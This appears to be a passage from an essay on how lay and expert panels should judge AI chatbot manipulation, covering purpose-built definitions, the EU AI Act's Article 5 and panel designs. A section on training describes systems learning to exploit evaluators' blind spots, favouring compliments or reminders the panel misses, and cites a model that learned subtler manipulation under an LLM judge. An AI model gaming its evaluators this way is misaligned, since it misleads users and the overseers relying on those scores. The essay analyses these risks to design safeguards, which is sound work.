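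A better reply is that a panel can consistently apply a published definition, whether or not it is the true one. Many professions rely on such conventions. This supports having written criteria, but not necessarily having experts apply them, since trained lay assessors might do so as well as professors would. The definition's authority comes from whoever adopted it.

Jongepier and Klenk point out that if manipulation has no common condition, there can't be one moral reason against all of it either. They say that comforting a friend and sulking to get your way are both arguably manipulative, but only the sulking is always bad. An expert panel that only called a chatbot "manipulative" would therefore leave its readers unsure whether to object. The panel would need to name the feature it had found, as Barnhill suggests.

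### A definition made for the purpose

Klenk distinguishes two tests for a definition of manipulation. The narrow test is only whether the definition covers all cases of manipulation and nothing else. The broad test also includes what will happen if people use the definition, and whether it is practical. He leaves open how much weight the practical considerations should have, and doubts that anyone has a proper theory of how to choose.

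A broad test is attractive for some uses of a verdict, but different uses call for different definitions. Kenton and colleagues, whom Klenk cites, chose a broad definition because a design that guards against more kinds of influence is safer. They admitted that it might be "too wide-ranging", and Klenk worries that it would overburden designers. The European Commission, by contrast, wants authorities to interpret the AI Act's prohibitions narrowly, because companies that break them face the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

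A designer and an authority can both be right to apply different concepts of manipulation, because the same mistake has different consequences. Wrongly treating compliments as manipulative would make a designer's chatbot slightly colder, but it could lead an authority to fine a company over harmless compliments.

The table shows one way of fitting the definition to the purpose.

| Use of the verdict | Suitable definition | Mistake to avoid most |
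|---|---|---|
| Research | A fixed list of tactics, each recorded separately | Criteria that change between studies |
| Product decisions | Influence that users would object to if they knew the facts | Releasing something that users would resent |
| Training | Broad, covering subtle tactics as well as blatant ones | Missing a tactic that works |
| Law | Narrow, with a threshold of harm | Punishing lawful persuasion |

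### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is the clearest example of a definition made for a purpose. The Commission breaks it down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
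4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The savings chatbot clearly meets the first condition, because the invented deadline is a deceptive technique. Omitting the losses and fees may be another, since the Commission cites an EU Court of Justice judgment that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. The chatbot plausibly meets the third condition too. The Commission says that an informed decision requires understanding the risks and benefits of each option, and the woman heard only about the benefits.

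The fourth condition depends on facts outside the transcript. The Commission's considerations include how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it can be reversed. If the woman moves a small sum that she can withdraw the next day without a fee, the harm is probably not significant. If she moves her whole pension into a fund that she can't leave for ten years, the harm may well be significant. The law might therefore treat the two cases differently, even if the transcripts were identical.

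One of the Commission's examples shows how far this departs from the ordinary meaning of manipulation. The Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, and says Article 5 doesn't prohibit it because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. Yet the heading above the example refers to manipulative systems. A chatbot can therefore comply with Article 5 and still manipulate people.

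The prohibition also departs from common assumptions about intention. Jongepier and Klenk quote Marcia Baron's example of an odd apology, in which someone apologises for manipulating a friend without meaning to or realising it. It sounds odd because we usually assume manipulation is intentional. Article 5 applies even if no human intended the manipulation, which makes sense for a law meant to protect people from harm. But the Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulative behaviour if the company took appropriate precautions against significant harm. A panel could apply this exception only if it knew what precautions the company took.

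Manipulation doesn't have to be covert either. The Commission says that it usually is, but that the prohibition also covers influence that people are aware of and can't control or resist.

On a lay panel, ordinary people judge the technique, whereas the legal test considers its likely effect on them. When a system affects a group, authorities must assess whether the technique would be likely to impair an average member's decisions. The Commission borrows this idea from consumer law, where the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Courts use their own judgement, rather than a poll, to decide how that consumer would react. The Commission has advised them to draw on behavioural evidence.

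An experiment on how users respond to false deadlines would therefore be more useful to an authority than a lay panel's opinion of the savings chatbot. If the influence is highly personalised, as the reminder was, the authority may also consider its effect on the particular person.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, says the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and did not suspend or defer the existing prohibitions. Radel-Cormann (2026) reports in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* that the regulation adds prohibitions to Article 5 from 2 December 2026 concerning systems that generate or alter certain realistic images and video.

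A definition can also fail at the purpose it was made for. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised the June 2023 draft for prohibiting distortions of behaviour but not of preferences. They argued that a system could change someone's preferences now and the harmful behaviour might come much later. The final text still refers to behaviour. Suppose a chatbot spends months making the woman more comfortable with risk but never recommends a fund, and a year later she loses her savings in one she found herself. An authority would find it hard to show that the chatbot had caused the loss, and a panel that read any single conversation might see nothing wrong.

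### Who gets to set the purpose?

Definitions made for a purpose are easy to abuse. A company that wanted to release a chatbot could define manipulation as making false statements, remove the false deadline, and announce that independent assessors had found no manipulation. The announcement would be true by the company's definition, but customers would understand "manipulation" in the ordinary sense.

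The simplest remedy is to use a different label, such as "Assessors found no false statements in 500 conversations", which shows customers what the panel looked for and doesn't imply anything about the compliment. The company should also have someone else set the definition before anybody reads the transcripts.

These rules prevent the worst abuses, but they don't remove the value judgement, because two authorities with the same purpose could still disagree about how much harm is significant. A legislature has a mandate to make that judgement for the public, but a panel of philosophers or a company's safety team does not. Research and product decisions are usually made without such a mandate, so the organiser should at least say who chose the definition and why.

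### When verdicts train the system

The choice of concept matters most when a developer uses the verdicts to train a system. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, so if the developer deducts points for replies the panel condemns, training pushes the system away from those replies and towards any effective tactics the panel overlooks.

The table gives an invented example. A chatbot can send an honest account of the fund, or the same account with one tactic added. Its score is the percentage of users who switch minus the percentage of replies that the panel condemns. The checklist includes false urgency but not compliments or reminders of commitments.

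| Reply | Users who switch | Condemned by lay panel | Score with lay panel | Condemned by checklist panel | Score with checklist panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest account | 30% | 0% | 30 | 0% | 30 |
| With a compliment | 40% | 5% | 35 | 0% | 40 |
| With a reminder | 45% | 75% | −30 | 0% | 45 |
| With a false deadline | 50% | 90% | −40 | 100% | −50 |

Without a panel, the false deadline would score best. Both panels get rid of it, but neither produces an honest chatbot. The system learns to use compliments from the lay panel's verdicts and reminders from the checklist panel's. Both panels would then report excellent results, with one condemning 5% of replies and the other none.

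A heavier penalty helps only if the panel condemns the tactic more often than it condemns honest replies. With the lay panel, the honest account scores best once the developer more than doubles the penalty. No penalty is heavy enough with the checklist panel, because that panel never condemns a reminder. If the lay panel also condemned 5% of honest replies by mistake, a heavier penalty would no longer help, because it would take the same number of points from the honest account as from the compliment.

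Combining the two panels doesn't solve the problem either. If the system loses points whenever either panel objects, compliments still score higher than honesty, because neither panel minds them much.

Consistency is usually an advantage of expert criteria, but it can be a weakness when the criteria are used to train an AI system. If assessors always apply a checklist the same way, they will keep missing the same kinds of manipulation, and a system that finds one of these gaps can rely on it. Changing the assessors or the criteria between training rounds would make the gaps harder to exploit, but it would also make scores harder to compare.

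Panels that object too readily can also do harm. If assessors treated every mention of possible losses as an appeal to fear, the system would learn to omit them, and that omission is one of the savings chatbot's worst faults.

Developers need far more verdicts than people can supply, so they would probably train a system on the verdicts of an LLM judge that imitates the panel. The judge would miss cues beyond those the panel misses. In Akbulut and colleagues' test on difficult replies, the judge agreed with the human labels 57.3% of the time, and people confirmed 69.9% of the cues it flagged. If both figures describe the same pooled set of labels, the judge must have missed more cues than it wrongly flagged, unless it marked a cue as present in more than about 71% of its labels. Akbulut and colleagues built their judge to evaluate a model, where missed cues are a modest problem, but a system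 trained on such verdicts would learn to use the cues that the judge misses.

There is some evidence that this happens. The Commission lists the "gaming" of human feedback among the ways a system could learn manipulative techniques that nobody intended. Williams and colleagues used an LLM judge as a filter, which sometimes led their model to manipulate more subtly. But no study discussed here has trained a system on the verdicts of a human legitimacy panel.

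A developer could guard against the problem by keeping a second panel whose verdicts never affect training. If the first panel condemned fewer and fewer replies while the second condemned as many as before, the system would have learned to please the first panel. This works only if the second panel has different blind spots. The protection also weakens if the developer keeps choosing whichever version of the system the second panel likes best.

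The developer can also look for another warning sign without a panel. In the example, an honest account persuades 30% of users, so if 45% switch after training, she should find out what persuaded the other 15%. She could ask users afterwards what the fund charges and how much it has lost in bad years. If more users switch but know no more about the fund, better information is unlikely to be the reason.

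### Six ways to build a panel

None of the manipulation studies discussed here compares different kinds of panel, so the arguments for each design rely on evidence from related tasks and on reasoning.

| Design | Who looks for tactics and false claims | Whose concept decides | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay only | Lay assessors | Lay | Lay ratings of empathy, emotional support and abusive language |
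| Expert only | Experts | The experts' chosen definition | Professors' labels for clear examples of eight cues |
| Mixed | Both | Depends on the numbers and the voting rule | Calculations only |
| Experts mark, lay assessors decide | Experts | Mostly lay | Users who saw labels on a chatbot's tactics |
| Deliberation after a briefing | Everyone, with help | Whatever emerges from the discussion | Training and discussion in studies of other tasks |
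| Separate verdicts | Each group for itself | Both, side by side | None for manipulation |

**A lay panel** suits an organiser who wants to tell the public what people like them thought. It should judge blatant tactics well, since a majority of five crowd workers agreed with researchers about abusive comments as well as the researchers agreed with each other. It is likely to miss more when a tactic seems kind. It needs a fact sheet with the terms of the offer.

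**An expert panel** makes the most sense when the criteria are technical, as they are in law. But there is little evidence that experts can judge manipulation well. The professors who worked with Akbulut and colleagues labelled only clear examples of tactics, not whole conversations. The trolley experiments also give little reason to expect philosophers' verdicts to be much steadier than other people's.

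**A mixed panel's** single verdict is the hardest to interpret, even though the mix looks like a fair compromise, because a few panelists who use a checklist can decide the verdict without readers knowing.

**Marking before voting** gives each group the work it is good at. Experts get the terms of the offer and the company's instructions to the chatbot, and mark every tactic, false claim and important omission. Lay assessors then decide whether the influence was acceptable.

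Suppose each of nine lay assessors has an even chance of noticing a tactic, and 80% of those who notice it object. Each assessor then has a 40% chance of objecting, and a majority condemns the conversation 27% of the time. If experts mark the tactic so that everybody notices it, this rises to 98%. If only 20% of those who notice the tactic object, marking it raises the rate from under 1% to just 2%. Marking would therefore help panels condemn tactics that most assessors object to but often miss, and would rarely lead them to condemn tactics that most assessors accept.

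That assumes the marks only inform people, and they may well do more. A highlighted compliment looks like an accusation, and labels may partly explain why Smith and colleagues' users became so critical of their chatbot. Experts could reduce the risk by describing each move neutrally and by marking honest moves too, such as a real deadline. An organiser could measure this effect by showing the marks to a random half of the lay assessors and including some conversations in which the experts had marked only honest moves. If the assessors who saw the marks condemned those conversations more often than the others did, the marks would be doing more than informing them.

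**Deliberation after a briefing** lets assessors share what they know. One member who understands investment funds could tell the other eight about the missing fees. But a confident member can also talk the others into a mistake, so their errors no longer cancel out. Whoever writes the briefing also has a lot of influence over the verdict, especially if the briefing defines manipulation.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that training and discussion would reduce disagreement only modestly. An hour of training did not close the gap between crowd workers and experts in the empathy study, and the researchers who labelled Reddit comments still disagreed after several rounds of discussing their guidelines. If a panel does deliberate, its members should vote privately before and after, so that the organiser can see what the discussion changed.

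**Separate verdicts** keep the lay and expert concepts apart. If both groups condemn a conversation, the company can hardly argue that the panel used the wrong concept. If only the experts do, the organiser can show the experts' marks to the lay group and have them vote again, to find out whether they missed the tactic or didn't mind it. If only the lay group does, the experts' checklist may lack something that ordinary people care about. If neither does, the conversation may be fine, or both groups may overlook the same kind of manipulation.

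For most purposes, the best choice is probably to combine marking with separate verdicts. Lay assessors would vote before and after seeing the marks, and the experts would record their own verdict under a definition they had chosen in advance. This takes more time and money than a single vote, because the lay assessors read each transcript twice and the experts must be paid. It also produces three results, when the organiser may have wanted one. A researcher can publish all three, and a product team can look into the differences. An authority enforcing Article 5 has to reach a single decision by applying the statutory test, and can use the panel's results only as evidence, if at all.
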